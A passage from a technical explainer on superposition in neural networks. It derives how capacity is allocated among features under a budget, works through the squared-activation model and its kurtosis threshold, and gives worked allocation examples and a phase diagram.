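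3. Adding up over the features, the loss of C′ is at least the loss of C minus Λ times the difference between the two totals. C already uses the whole budget and Λ is not negative, so C′ can't have a lower loss.

If every m_i is strictly decreasing, there is only one optimum. If all N features are also identical, each must get a share of D/N, because swapping two unequal shares would produce a second optimum.

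With increasing returns, sharing is unstable. Suppose two features are partly represented and have equal marginal loss reductions. Moving a little capacity from one to the other makes the marginal loss reduction larger for the feature that gains capacity than for the one that loses it, so further transfers in the same direction keep lowering the loss until one of them reaches 0 or 1. The optimum can therefore contain at most one partly represented feature. It can't contain exactly one, because the other capacities would all be 0 or 1 and the total, D, is a whole number. Every feature therefore has a capacity of 0 or 1, and there is no superposition.

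Constant returns are the borderline case. If every feature has the same constant m_i, all divisions that use the whole budget are equally good, whether or not they involve sharing.

Returns can also increase at first and diminish later. Suppose there are eight identical features and three dimensions, and capacity C lowers a feature's loss by 3C² − 2C³. An equal split gives each feature ⅜ of a dimension and lowers the total loss by 2.53. Giving three features a full dimension each lowers it by 3. The best division lowers it by 3.375. It gives four features ¾ of a dimension each and the other four nothing, so some features share dimensions while others identical to them get no capacity.

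Guo and colleagues observed something like this in their version of the Anthropic model. They gave 10,000 features the same importance and frequency, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into one group with embedding vectors of almost zero length and another with vectors of ordinary length. The represented features always outnumbered the dimensions, so they still overlapped. In wider networks, every feature was represented.

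A separable loss can't produce that split if returns strictly diminish, or the overlap if they strictly increase. Returns that rise and then fall could produce both, but this is only one possible explanation. Guo and colleagues explained the split by comparing the loss from omitting a feature, which is the same at any width, with the interference from including it, which shrinks as the network gets wider.

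### When one feature's share affects another's value

Separability makes m_i depend only on C_i, so once Λ is known, each feature's best share can be found without considering the others. It also means that diminishing returns for each feature are enough to make the whole problem convex.

Without separability, the second of these can fail. Take two features with the loss

L = 5 − 4C_1 − 4C_2 + ½C_1² + ½C_2² + 2C_1C_2

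Each feature has diminishing returns if the other's capacity stays fixed. But the last term makes capacity for one feature less valuable when the other has some, as might happen if the two carried similar information. With a budget of one dimension, an equal split has a loss of 1.75, and giving everything to either feature has a loss of 1.5. The equal split is again the worst choice, even though the marginal loss reductions are equal there.

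Some objectives that aren't sums can be turned into sums. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses the same pricing rule to divide money among the phases of an AI coding system, such as planning and revising. In one version, the quality of the final program is the product of the phases' qualities. The logarithm of that product is a sum and is largest at the same division, so a single price solves the problem. On 150 programming tasks, with half the system's normal spending, this version kept 94.4% of the normal quality, compared with 88.1% when a language model chose the division directly.

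No such trick is known to work for neural network losses in general. The squared model doesn't need one, because its loss is separable when written in terms of capacity.

### What the rule assumes

One of the two assumptions Scherlis and colleagues listed is that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, so the best embedding can use the whole budget. If capacity beyond some point increased the loss, part of the budget might go unused, and the Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint would then be zero.

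The other assumption is that every allocation within the limits has an embedding matrix W that realizes it. The exchange argument depends on this, because transferring capacity can't lower the loss if no W has the resulting shares. For instance, if embeddings could only take regular shapes such as opposite pairs and triangles, shares would be restricted to values like ½ and ⅔. Two features could then keep different marginal loss reductions because no small transfer between them would be possible.

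Taken literally, this assumption is too strong. Two features in two dimensions can't have capacities of 1 and ½. If the first has a capacity of 1, the vectors are perpendicular, so the second also has a capacity of 1 (or 0, if its vector is zero). But Scherlis and colleagues proved the assumption for allocations that add up to exactly D, and the exchange argument compares only those.

The derivation also relies on L being differentiable, which isn't guaranteed. L is the loss of the best embedding for a given set of capacities, and a small change in the capacities could make a quite different arrangement the best one. L would then have a kink at that point, and it might not be convex even if the loss for each arrangement was.

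The argument requires only a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, a limit on the total, and the two assumptions, not the specific formula for capacity. The leverage score would work equally well, which is partly why Scherlis and colleagues presented it. However, the curves of m_i can depend on the choice of measure. Inefficient embeddings can also have leverage scores that add up to D, so the lowest loss for a given set of leverage scores can be lower than for the same set of capacities.

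## Working out what capacity is worth in a model with squared activations

To apply the allocation rule to a network, a researcher needs the curve of each feature's marginal loss reduction against its capacity. Nobody can write down these curves for a typical network. Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether any model of superposition has a closed-form solution. The squared model of Scherlis and colleagues has one, and its curves can be derived in a page of algebra.

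### The model

The target and the prediction are

y = v_1 x_1² + v_2 x_2² + … + v_N x_N²

ỹ = ‖Wx‖² + b

Here ‖Wx‖² is the sum of the squared activations of the D neurons, and the bias b is a constant that training adjusts along with W. The loss is the average of (ỹ − y)² over all inputs.

The features are independent and have the same distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The importances v_i are positive, since a sum of squares can't reproduce a negative term.

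The distribution affects the loss only through its kurtosis k, which is the average of x_i⁴ for a feature with this mean and variance. Since x_i² has an average of 1, its variance is k − 1, so k is never below 1 and equals 1 only if x_i is always +1 or −1. Kurtosis is 1.8 for a uniform distribution, 3 for a Gaussian, and 6 for a Laplace distribution. A feature that is usually 0 and occasionally large has a high kurtosis, because the fourth power exaggerates large values.

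Few practical networks use squared activations. In *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019) called the activation stylized but noted that it approximates other nonlinear functions to second order.

### Deriving the expected loss

The expected loss depends only on the lengths of the embedding vectors and the overlaps between them. The derivation takes four steps.

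1. **Write out the error.** Expanding ‖Wx‖² gives a square for each feature and a product for each pair of features. Subtracting the target leaves

   ỹ − y = Σ_i (n_i − v_i) x_i² + 2 Σ_{i<j} (w_i · w_j) x_i x_j + b

   where n_i is the squared length of w_i, and i < j means that the sum counts each pair once.

2. **Choose the bias.** The average of x_i² is 1 and the average of x_i x_j is 0, so the average error is b plus the sum of all the differences n_i − v_i. A nonzero average error only adds to the loss. The best b cancels it, which has the same effect as replacing every x_i² in the error with x_i² − 1.

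3. **Square the error and discard the products that average to zero.** The error is now a sum of terms in x_i² − 1 and terms in x_i x_j. Squaring it multiplies every term by every other, but the product of two different terms always averages to zero. For (x_i² − 1)(x_j² − 1), independence means that the average is the product of two averages, and both are 0. Any other product of different terms contains at least one feature that appears only once, such as x_3 in (x_1 x_2)(x_1 x_3). Independence lets the average of that feature, which is 0, factor out.

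4. **Average what is left.** Only the square of each term survives. The average of (x_i² − 1)² is k − 1. The average of x_i² x_j² is 1 × 1 = 1, again because the features are independent.

The result is

expected loss = (k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

The last sum runs over i ≠ j and so counts each pair twice, which is why its coefficient is 2 and not 4.

Steps 3 and 4 require more than uncorrelated features. Two features that are never active on the same input can still be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose both have importance 1 and a neuron receives x_1 + x_2. The neuron then computes x_1² + x_2² exactly, because x_1 x_2 is always 0. The true loss is 0, but the formula gives 4. Scherlis and colleagues require only uncorrelated features when they introduce the formula in the main text, but the proof in their appendix assumes independent ones.

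Gamarnik and colleagues derived nearly the same expression three years earlier, while studying when gradient descent can recover the weights of a network with squared activations. Their model has no bias, so their loss contains one more term, the square of the average error, which training a bias removes.

### Correlations that the model invents

The part of the loss with n_i − v_i penalizes giving a feature the wrong strength, and the part with w_i · w_j penalizes interference between features. Scherlis and colleagues interpret both parts in terms of covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together.

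The covariance of the target with x_i² is (k − 1)v_i, and that of the prediction is (k − 1)n_i. The network therefore reproduces the relationship between x_i² and the target in the data if n_i = v_i.

The target has zero covariance with x_i x_j, the product of two different features, but the prediction's covariance with that product is 2(w_i · w_j). So unless the two embedding vectors are perpendicular, the model's output varies with a product that is uncorrelated with the target. The interference part of the loss is the sum of the squares of these spurious covariances, one for each pair of features.

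Kurtosis multiplies the penalty for wrong strengths but not the penalty for interference. Omitting a feature that varies mainly through rare, large values causes rare but very large errors. Interference depends on the product of two features, which has a variance of 1 whatever their kurtosis, since such features are seldom large together.

The trade-off appears with two features of importance 1 and a single neuron. If the neuron receives only x_1, the network has the wrong strength for feature 2 and the loss is k − 1. If the neuron receives x_1 + x_2, both strengths are right, but the error is 2x_1 x_2 and the loss is 4. Sharing gives the lower loss only if k is above 5.

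But the network can also turn both features down. With the squared length of each vector at n, the loss from sharing is

2(k − 1)(n − 1)² + 4n²

At k = 4, the loss is 3 if the neuron is dedicated to one feature and 4 if two features share it at full strength. Sharing it with n = 0.6 lowers the loss to 2.4, because the reduction in interference outweighs the error from understating both features by 40%. If the lengths are free to adjust, sharing is better for every k above 3.

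### Rewriting the loss in terms of capacity

The capacity formula contains the same squared overlaps as the interference part of the loss. Rearranging it gives

squared overlaps of feature i with all others = n_i² (1 − C_i) / C_i

Substituting this into the expected loss gives a sum with one term for each feature:

(k − 1)(n_i − v_i)² + 2n_i² (1 − C_i) / C_i

Scherlis and colleagues found this form surprising, because interference involves pairs of features, yet each term contains the length and capacity of only one. The form works because the capacity of feature i already summarizes all of its overlaps with other features. The overlap between features i and j affects both of their capacities, so each of the two terms includes half of the resulting loss.

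For a given capacity, the best length makes the derivative with respect to n_i zero:

2(k − 1)(n_i − v_i) + 4n_i (1 − C_i) / C_i = 0

n_i = (k − 1) v_i C_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)

A feature with a full dimension has n_i = v_i, the right strength. With less capacity, n_i is below v_i, and it shrinks to 0 as the capacity does. In the example with k = 4, each feature has a capacity of ½, and the formula gives 3 × ½ / (½ + 2) = 0.6, as before.

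Putting the best length back into the term for feature i gives the loss per feature:

L_i(C_i) = 2(k − 1) v_i² (1 − C_i) / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)

This is the function to use in the general rule. It equals 0 for a feature with a full dimension. For a feature with no capacity, it equals (k − 1)v_i², which is the variance the feature contributes to the target. For the two features with half a dimension each, it gives a total of 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, which matches the direct calculation.

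The formula sets each feature's length independently, but the lengths in a real embedding constrain one another. Suppose two features of importance 1 share a single dimension, with capacities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a kurtosis of 9. The formula gives optimal squared lengths of n_1 = 0.94 and n_2 = 0.5. But two features in one dimension divide it in proportion to their squared lengths, so n_1 must be four times n_2. With these capacities, the lowest loss a real W can reach is 5.47, compared with the formula's 4.47.

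The sum of the L_i is therefore a lower bound on the loss of every embedding, but for some divisions of the budget, no embedding attains it. Scherlis and colleagues minimized the sum first and then checked whether an embedding attains that minimum. At the division that minimizes the sum, some W has both the right capacities and the right lengths, so the simplified problem and the real one have the same minimum. In the example, the best division is the equal one, where the formula and the real embedding both give a loss of 3.2.

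### Diminishing returns above a kurtosis of 3

Differentiating L_i gives the marginal loss reduction:

m_i = −dL_i/dC_i = 2(k − 1)² v_i² / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)²

By the formula for the best length, this equals 2(n_i / C_i)². So two partly represented features with the same marginal loss reduction also have the same ratio of squared length to capacity.

A feature's importance v_i scales its whole curve by v_i², so doubling the importance makes every bit of capacity four times as valuable. The shape of the curve depends only on the kurtosis k. The first bit of capacity is worth (k − 1)² v_i² / 2 per unit, and the last bit is worth 2v_i² per unit regardless of k.

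Differentiating again gives

d²L_i/dC_i² = 4(k − 1)² (k − 3) v_i² / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)³

The denominator is positive for every capacity from 0 to 1 if k is above 1, since (k − 3)C_i + 2 lies between 2 and k − 1. The sign therefore depends on k − 3 alone:

- If k is above 3, the loss is convex in C_i and returns diminish.
- If k is exactly 3, the loss is a straight line, L_i = 2v_i²(1 − C_i), and returns are constant.
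- If k is below 3, the loss is concave and returns increase.

The table shows the loss from one feature of importance 1 in each case.

| Capacity | Loss if k = 1.8 | Loss if k = 3 | Loss if k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| ¼ | 0.71 | 1.50 | 3.43 |
| ½ | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| ¾ | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a kurtosis of 9, the first quarter of a dimension removes 57% of the loss and the last quarter removes 8%, so features of similar importance should share dimensions. At a kurtosis of 1.8, the first quarter removes 12% and the last removes 45%, so a small fraction of a dimension helps little.

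The total is a sum of separate terms, so the earlier results for separable losses apply. Features can share dimensions at the optimum if k is above 3, and each gets a capacity of 0 or 1 if k is below 3. At exactly 3, it makes no difference how features of equal importance divide the budget.

In discussing their phase diagram, Scherlis and colleagues call the marginal curves for dense features convex in one sentence and concave a few sentences later. They mean that these curves rise with capacity, while the curves for sparse features fall. Readers of the original paper can avoid this confusion by relying on the second derivative.

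### A second route to the number 3

The algebra shows that returns to capacity switch between diminishing and increasing at a kurtosis of 3, but it barely explains why. A different argument, which isn't in Scherlis and colleagues' paper, gives the same threshold without using the concept of capacity.

Let A = WᵀW − diag(v), where diag(v) is the N × N matrix with the importances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal entries of A are the errors in strength, n_i − v_i, and the other entries are the overlaps w_i · w_j. The expected loss is then

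2‖A‖_F² + (k − 3) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)²

where ‖A‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the entries.

At k = 3, only 2‖A‖_F² remains in the loss. An error in strength and an overlap of the same size then add the same amount to the loss per entry, and training brings WᵀW as close as possible to diag(v). The rank of WᵀW is at most D, because the embedding vectors lie in D dimensions. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest matrix of limited rank keeps the D largest eigenvalues of diag(v) and sets the others to zero. These eigenvalues are the feature importances, so the best embedding gives a full dimension to each of the D most important features and drops the rest, for a loss of 2v_i² per dropped feature. If several features tie for the last place, mixtures of them do equally well, as the straight-line loss implies.

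The Gaussian marks this boundary because a cloud of points drawn from independent Gaussians with equal variance looks the same from every direction, so only the target distinguishes the feature axes. With any other kurtosis, the loss treats the feature axes differently from other directions. Kurtosis above 3 puts extra weight on errors in strength, which makes overlap matter relatively less to the loss, and kurtosis below 3 does the opposite.

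The argument extends to every kurtosis k below 3. Since k − 1 is then less than 2, the expected loss is at least (k − 1)‖A‖_F², a bound that Gamarnik and colleagues also proved for their version of the model. By the Eckart–Young theorem, ‖A‖_F² is at least the sum of v_i² over all but the D most important features. Giving each of those D features its own dimension achieves the resulting bound on the loss, so no embedding has a lower expected loss. Unlike the formula for L_i, this proof applies to actual embeddings and doesn't assume that the lengths are independent.

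Training finds this solution when the inputs are Gaussian, at least in large networks. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, 2025) trained a network of squaring neurons to imitate a wider one whose neurons differed in importance. Their loss has the same form, except that it subtracts each neuron's average output instead of using a trained bias. They proved that as the number of inputs grows, the loss approaches that of a network that fits the most important of the wider network's neurons exactly and ignores the others. The trained network learns these neurons one at a time, each in a time inversely proportional to its importance. To prove this for training on individual examples, they kept the weight vectors perpendicular and of unit length, then fitted the lengths in a short final stage. They conjectured that ordinary training would do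 as well, and a simulation supported this.

### Converting sparsity into kurtosis

Suppose a feature is active with probability p. When it is active it takes a random value z with mean 0, and otherwise it is 0. For the feature to have a variance of 1, z must have a variance of 1/p, because it contributes only a fraction p of the time. The fourth moment of the feature is then

k = p × (average of z⁴) = p × Kurt(z) × (1/p)² = Kurt(z) / p

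where Kurt(z) is the kurtosis of the active values alone. Halving the frequency of a feature doubles its kurtosis.

| Value when active | Kurt(z) | Kurtosis k | Returns diminish if | k at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +a or −a, equally likely | 1 | 1/p | p < ⅓ | 10 |
| Uniform between −a and a | 1.8 | 1.8/p | p < 0.6 | 18 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3/p | p < 1 | 30 |

So for uniform values, sharing can lower the loss only if the features are absent more than 40% of the time. The three kurtoses in the earlier table of losses correspond to uniform features that are active 100%, 60% and 20% of the time. Gaussian values are already at the threshold without sparsity, so any sparsity takes them past it.

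Since no distribution has a kurtosis below 1, a feature of this kind that is active less than a third of the time always has a kurtosis above 3. Returns can also diminish without sparsity. A feature with a Laplace distribution is never exactly 0, but its kurtosis of 6 is high enough.

The conversion can mislead readers about what happens as features become rarer, because holding the variance at 1 means that rarer features must also be stronger when they appear. For example, a uniform feature active 1% of the time has to range between about −17 and 17. This increase in strength is why the loss from omitting a feature, (k − 1)v_i², grows without limit as p falls.

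Without this rescaling, the result looks more like the earlier account of sparsity, in which the loss from omitting a feature is proportional to p and the loss from sharing is proportional to p². Suppose a network has a single neuron and two features, both with importance 1, that are +1 or −1 when active. If the network omits one feature, the loss is the variance of its square, p(1 − p). If it adds the two features at full strength, the error is 2x_1 x_2 and the loss is 4p². For features that are active 1% of the time, the losses are 0.0099 and 0.0004. They are equal at p = 0.2, where the kurtosis is 5, which matches the break-even point found before the network could adjust the lengths. With the best lengths, the break-even point moves to p = ⅓, where the kurtosis is 3.

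### Where the threshold does not apply

Shi and colleagues caution that the fourth-moment result belongs to centered, independent features and to this particular loss. Both limits matter in practice.

Many natural features aren't centered. For example, a feature that records whether something is present might be 0 or 1. Suppose two such features of importance 1 are each on half the time, independently, and the target is still the sum of their squares. If the neuron receives only one feature, the loss is 0.25. If it receives both with n = 4/9 and the best bias, the loss is 0.056. Sharing gives a much lower loss even though these features are far from sparse and their kurtosis, measured around their mean, is 1.

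The threshold fails here because both features are positive whenever they are on. The product x_1 x_2 is then large exactly when the target is large, so the interference is partly useful signal. The derivation assumed that products have no covariance with the target, which depends on the features having mean 0.

An on/off feature does satisfy the assumptions if we subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the feature is on with probability p, its kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is above 3 when p is below about 0.21 or above about 0.79. A feature that is almost always on also counts as heavy-tailed, because its variation comes from the rare inputs where it is off. But the network then receives the centered values and has to add up their squares, which is a different task from adding up the squares of the original values.

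Changing the activation also moves the threshold. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied narrow networks that imitate wider ones, again with Gaussian inputs, in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* The wider network's neurons were all equally important and had perpendicular weight vectors. In the squared model at a kurtosis of 3, sharing a neuron among equally important features would work exactly as well as dedicating it to one of them.

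With the S-shaped activation erf, sharing was better. The researchers compared solutions in which each neuron of the narrow network either copies one neuron of the wider network or averages a group of them. They proved that in the best of these solutions, all but one of the narrow network's neurons copy one neuron each, and the last averages all the remaining neurons of the wider network. In experiments, training always reached this solution if the narrow network had less than about 46% as many neurons as the wider one. Above about 60%, each neuron of the narrow network approximately copied a different neuron of the wider one. ReLU networks gave similar results.

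The difference probably arises because erf is nearly linear for small inputs. A sum of linear functions is itself a linear function of one direction, so one neuron can approximate the sum of many, and sharing helps even without heavy tails. The square function has no linear part, so sharing a neuron doesn't have this benefit.

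## Calculating the allocation

The allocation rule and the curves from the squared model now combine into a formula for each feature's share. Partly represented features all have a marginal loss reduction of 2(n_i / C_i)² = Λ, and therefore the same ratio of squared length to capacity. Call this length ratio λ, so that Λ = 2λ². (Scherlis and colleagues write λ for both quantities.)

### A formula for each share

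Dividing the best length by C_i gives

n_i / C_i = (k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)

Setting this equal to λ and solving for C_i gives, for a kurtosis above 3,

C_i = (k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)λ) − 2 / (k − 3)

If the result is negative, as it is for a very unimportant feature, the allocation rule sets the share to 0 because even the first increment of capacity is worth less than Λ. A very important feature has a result above 1, which means that even its last increment is worth more than Λ, so its share is 1.

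Everything in the formula except λ is known in advance, and we find λ by requiring the clipped shares to add up to the budget D. Only the features' relative importance matters, because doubling every v_i doubles λ and leaves the shares unchanged.

Substituting the share into the loss per feature gives a short expression for what a partly represented feature still adds to the loss:

L_i = 2(k − 1)v_i(λ − v_i) / (k − 3)

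### The band of importances that share

Under this formula, capacity rises linearly with importance, from 0 at v_i = 2λ/(k − 1) to 1 at v_i = λ. Features with importances between these two values share dimensions. Less important features get no capacity, and more important ones get a dimension each.

The position of the band depends on λ, and therefore on all the features and on D. Its width, measured as the ratio of its top to its bottom, is (k − 1)/2 and depends only on kurtosis. This is because a feature's first increment of capacity is worth ((k − 1)/2)² times as much as its last, and the value of capacity grows with the square of importance. So if one feature is (k − 1)/2 times as important as another, its last increment is worth exactly as much as the other's first.

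Sparsity allows features of very different importance to share dimensions. A uniform feature that is active on 20% of inputs has a kurtosis of 9, and at that kurtosis the most important feature in the band can be four times as important as the least. If the features are active on 5% of inputs, the kurtosis is 36 and the maximum ratio is 17.5. At 1%, the maximum ratio is 89.5.

The ratio (k − 1)/2 also provides a quick test for whether any features share dimensions. When features are ranked by importance, none share if feature D is at least (k − 1)/2 times as important as feature D + 1, because some λ then puts the top D features at or above the band and all the others at or below it. For example, if a layer has ten dimensions and the tenth feature is five times as important as the eleventh, no features share at a kurtosis of 9, where the ratio is 4, but some do at a kurtosis of 33, where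 it is 16.

### Finding λ for five features

With five features of importance 4, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, two dimensions, and a kurtosis of 9, the formula becomes C_i = 1.333v_i/λ − 0.333, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

As λ rises, no feature's share increases, so the total falls. Bisection makes use of this. Start with one value of λ that makes the total too large and one that makes it too small, try the midpoint, and keep the half of the interval that still contains the answer. A starting interval always exists. If λ equals the smallest importance, every feature gets a full dimension, and if λ is (k − 1)/2 times the largest importance, none gets any. Here a narrower interval, from 1 to 2, is enough:

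| λ tried | Shares of features 1 to 5 | Total | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.33, 0 | 3.33 | raise λ |
| 2 | 1, 0.33, 0.33, 0, 0 | 1.67 | lower λ |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.56, 0.56, 0.11, 0 | 2.22 | raise λ |
| 1.75 | 1, 0.43, 0.43, 0.05, 0 | 1.90 | lower λ |
| 1.625 | 1, 0.49, 0.49, 0.08, 0 | 2.05 | raise λ |

Ten more steps would narrow the interval by a factor of about a thousand. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen use the same search to divide money among the phases of their coding system, raising the price whenever the total exceeds the budget.

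There is also an exact method. If we know which features are partly represented, λ follows from one linear equation in 1/λ. Let F be the number of features with a full dimension, P the number that are partly represented, and S the sum of the importances of those P features. Adding up their shares and setting the total to D − F gives

λ = (k − 1)S / ((k − 3)(D − F) + 2P)

The table shows that feature 1 has a full dimension, features 2, 3 and 4 share another, and feature 5 gets nothing. So F = 1, P = 3 and S = 2.5, and λ = 8 × 2.5 / (6 + 6) = 5/3. The shares are 1, 0.467, 0.467, 0.067 and 0.

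Without the table, we would have to guess which features to clip and then check the guess, a method optimization researchers call pegging. For decades they have studied the general problem of dividing one resource among uses with convex costs and individual limits, because it also arises in warehousing, investment and survey sampling. *New Lagrangian dual algorithms for solving the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem* (Hu, Kou and Yuan, 2024) traces bisection on the multiplier to a 1958 paper by Charnes and Cooper on search theory, and pegging to a 1975 paper by Luss and Gupta.

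Patriksson and Strömberg (2015), in *Algorithms for the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem*, describe the pegging procedure. It starts by solving the problem with no limits on individual shares, then adds up how far the results exceed the upper limits and how far they fall short of the lower ones. It fixes only the features on the side with the larger total and solves again for the rest. For the five features this takes three rounds:

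1. With no limits, λ is 2.4 and the shares are 1.89, 0.22, 0.22, −0.06 and −0.28. The excess above 1 is 0.89 and the shortfall below 0 is 0.33. The excess is larger, so feature 1 gets exactly 1.
2. Dividing the remaining dimension among the other four gives λ = 1.49 and shares of 0.56, 0.56, 0.12 and −0.24. Only feature 5 is out of range, so it gets 0.
3. Dividing the dimension among features 2, 3 and 4 gives λ = 5/3, with every share in range.

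Fixing both sides at once in round 1 would have wrongly removed feature 4, whose share was negative at that stage but is positive at the optimum. Features 2 and 3 would then have half a dimension each, and the loss would be 5.28 instead of the optimal 5.19. The rule avoids this error because, when the excess is larger than the shortfall, the clipped shares add up to less than D, so the correct λ must be lower. Lowering λ can bring feature 4 back but can't push feature 1 below 1.

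Patriksson and Strömberg tested both approaches on problems with up to 30 million variables and found that running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Their improved version of pegging was the fastest.

### What changes with more dimensions or sparser features

The next table repeats the calculation with three dimensions, and then with the original two and a kurtosis of 33. The last row shows the lowest loss possible when features don't share dimensions and each of the D most important features has its own.

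| | k = 9, D = 2 | k = 9, D = 3 | k = 33, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (v = 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Features 2 and 3 (v = 1) | 0.467 each | 0.867 each | 0.413 each |
| Feature 4 (v = 0.5) | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0.173 |
| Feature 5 (v = 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length ratio λ | 1.67 | 1.11 | 2.22 |
| Band that shares | 0.42 to 1.67 | 0.28 to 1.11 | 0.14 to 2.22 |
| Loss | 5.19 | 1.49 | 7.37 |
| Loss without sharing | 10.08 | 2.08 | 40.32 |

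In the original case, sharing cuts the loss by almost half. Features 2 and 3 are equally important, and without sharing, the network would have to drop one of them. With sharing, features 2 and 3 each add 1.78 to the loss, feature 4 adds 1.56 and feature 5 adds 0.08.

The third dimension goes entirely to features that were already sharing. Features 2 and 3 gain 0.4 each and feature 4 gains 0.2, in proportion to their importance. Gains are proportional to importance whenever no feature enters or leaves the band, because the formula multiplies v_i by 1/λ and only 1/λ changes. The band moves down, but its top is still four times its bottom.

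With a fourth dimension, features 1 to 4 each get their own dimension. Feature 5 still gets nothing, because feature 4 is five times as important and the band only covers a factor of four. Any λ from 0.4 to 0.5 produces this allocation, because no feature has a fractional share that would determine λ exactly.

Raising the kurtosis to 33 widens the band in both directions without changing the budget. Features 2 and 3 each lose 0.053 of a dimension, and feature 4 gains 0.107. Feature 5 remains just below the band and gets a share only if the kurtosis is above 47. At a kurtosis of 7 or less, feature 4 gets no share, and features 2 and 3 divide the second dimension equally.

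As kurtosis grows without limit, the formula approaches C_i = v_i/λ, so features that share dimensions receive capacity in proportion to their importance. With two dimensions, the five features would then receive 1, 0.385, 0.385, 0.192 and 0.038, so feature 1 keeps a dimension to itself even when features are extremely sparse.

The losses in the two columns for D = 2 aren't directly comparable, because the variance of the target is proportional to k − 1. Sharing reduces the loss by 49% at a kurtosis of 9 and by 82% at a kurtosis of 33.

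### A kurtosis of 3 or less

The formula for C_i doesn't apply when the kurtosis k is 3 or less. At k = 3 it divides by zero, and below 3 its results are misleading because returns to capacity are increasing. For example, when two features with importances 1.2 and 1 share one dimension and the kurtosis is 2, the formula gives 0.36 of the dimension to the more important feature and 0.64 to the other, for a loss of 1.65. Giving the whole dimension to the more important feature lowers the loss to 1.

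The correct rule, derived earlier, gives one dimension to each of the D most important features. In the example with five features, two dimensions and a kurtosis k of 1.8, the squared importances of the three features left out sum to 1.26. The loss is k − 1 times that sum, 0.8 × 1.26, or about 1.01.

Features 2 and 3 tie for the second dimension, so either can have it. At a kurtosis of exactly 3, they can also divide it in any proportion, and the loss is 2.52 in every case.

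Searching for λ is slightly harder at k = 3 because no single λ gives a total of 2. With λ just below 1, features 1, 2 and 3 each get a full dimension, for a total of 3. With λ just above 1, only feature 1 gets a dimension, so the total drops to 1. The algorithms of Hu and colleagues handle such cases by mixing the two solutions until the total is right. Mixing them equally here gives features 2 and 3 half a dimension each, which is one of the optimal divisions.

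### When one feature differs from the rest

To see how importance and kurtosis interact, Scherlis and colleagues gave one feature an importance of V and the other N − 1 features an importance of 1. When kurtosis is above 3, two values of V mark the boundaries between the first feature getting no capacity, a fraction of a dimension, and a full dimension. These boundaries are easiest to find by looking at the other features.

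1. **Where the feature starts to get capacity.** At this boundary its share is still 0, so the others have D/(N − 1) each. For a feature with v = 1, the length ratio is λ = (k − 1)/((k − 3)C + 2), where C is its share. The bottom of the band is 2λ/(k − 1), so

   V_low = 2(N − 1) / ((k − 3)D + 2(N − 1))

2. **Where the feature gets a full dimension.** Its share is now 1, so the others have (D − 1)/(N − 1) each. The top of the band is λ itself, so

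   V_high = (k − 1)(N − 1) / ((k − 3)(D − 1) + 2(N − 1))

With six features, three dimensions and a kurtosis of 18, the five ordinary features have 0.6 of a dimension each at the lower boundary, which makes λ = 17/11 and V_low = 0.18. At the upper boundary they have 0.4 each, and V_high = λ = 17/8 = 2.125. Between the boundaries, the unusual feature's share rises from 0 to 1, reaching 0.21 at V = 0.5, exactly ½ at V = 1, and 0.95 at V = 2.

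| Kurtosis | Frequency of a uniform feature | No capacity below | Full dimension above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.63 | 1.43 |
| 9 | 20% | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 18 | 10% | 0.18 | 2.125 |
| 180 | 1% | 0.018 | 2.46 |

The two boundaries behave differently as features become sparser. The lower one falls towards 0 roughly as 1/k, so almost any feature eventually gets some capacity. The upper one approaches (N − 1)/(D − 1), which is 2.5 here, and never exceeds it. A feature more than 2.5 times as important as the others therefore has a dimension to itself at every level of sparsity. This limit comes from the proportional division at very high kurtosis, where a feature with V = 2.5 would receive 2.5/7.5 of three dimensions, which is exactly one. (With only one dimension there is no such limit, and V_high is (k − 1)/2.)

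### The phase diagram

Scherlis and colleagues plotted these results for six features and three dimensions. One axis shows the relative importance of the unusual feature, the other shows sparsity, and color shows that feature's capacity. They call the plot a phase diagram, after the charts physicists use to show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

In the dense part of the diagram, where kurtosis is below 3, there are only two regions. The feature has no capacity if V is below 1 and a full dimension if V is above 1.

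The line where this jump occurs ends at V = 1 and k = 3, which Scherlis and colleagues call the critical point. At this point, all six features are equally important and returns are constant, so the feature could have any capacity from 0 to 1.

In the sparser part of the diagram, a wedge-shaped third region, where the feature shares dimensions, widens from the critical point. The wedge is very narrow near that point. At a kurtosis of 3.1, the feature's share rises from 0 to 1 as V goes from 0.97 to 1.03, which would look like a jump on most plots. The change becomes more gradual as kurtosis increases.

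Some physical systems have diagrams of this kind. The boundary between liquid water and steam, for example, ends at a critical point, beyond which one changes gradually into the other. Scherlis and colleagues found the resemblance closest when they tracked the feature's marginal loss reduction instead of its capacity. When the kurtosis k is below 3, this quantity jumps from (k − 1)²/2 to 2 as V crosses 1. The jump is from 0.32 to 2 at a kurtosis of 1.8, and it shrinks to zero at the critical point. One difference they noted is that the marginal loss reduction has kinks at the edges of the wedge. It's also unclear whether anything corresponds to the critical exponents that describe how physical quantities behave near a critical point.

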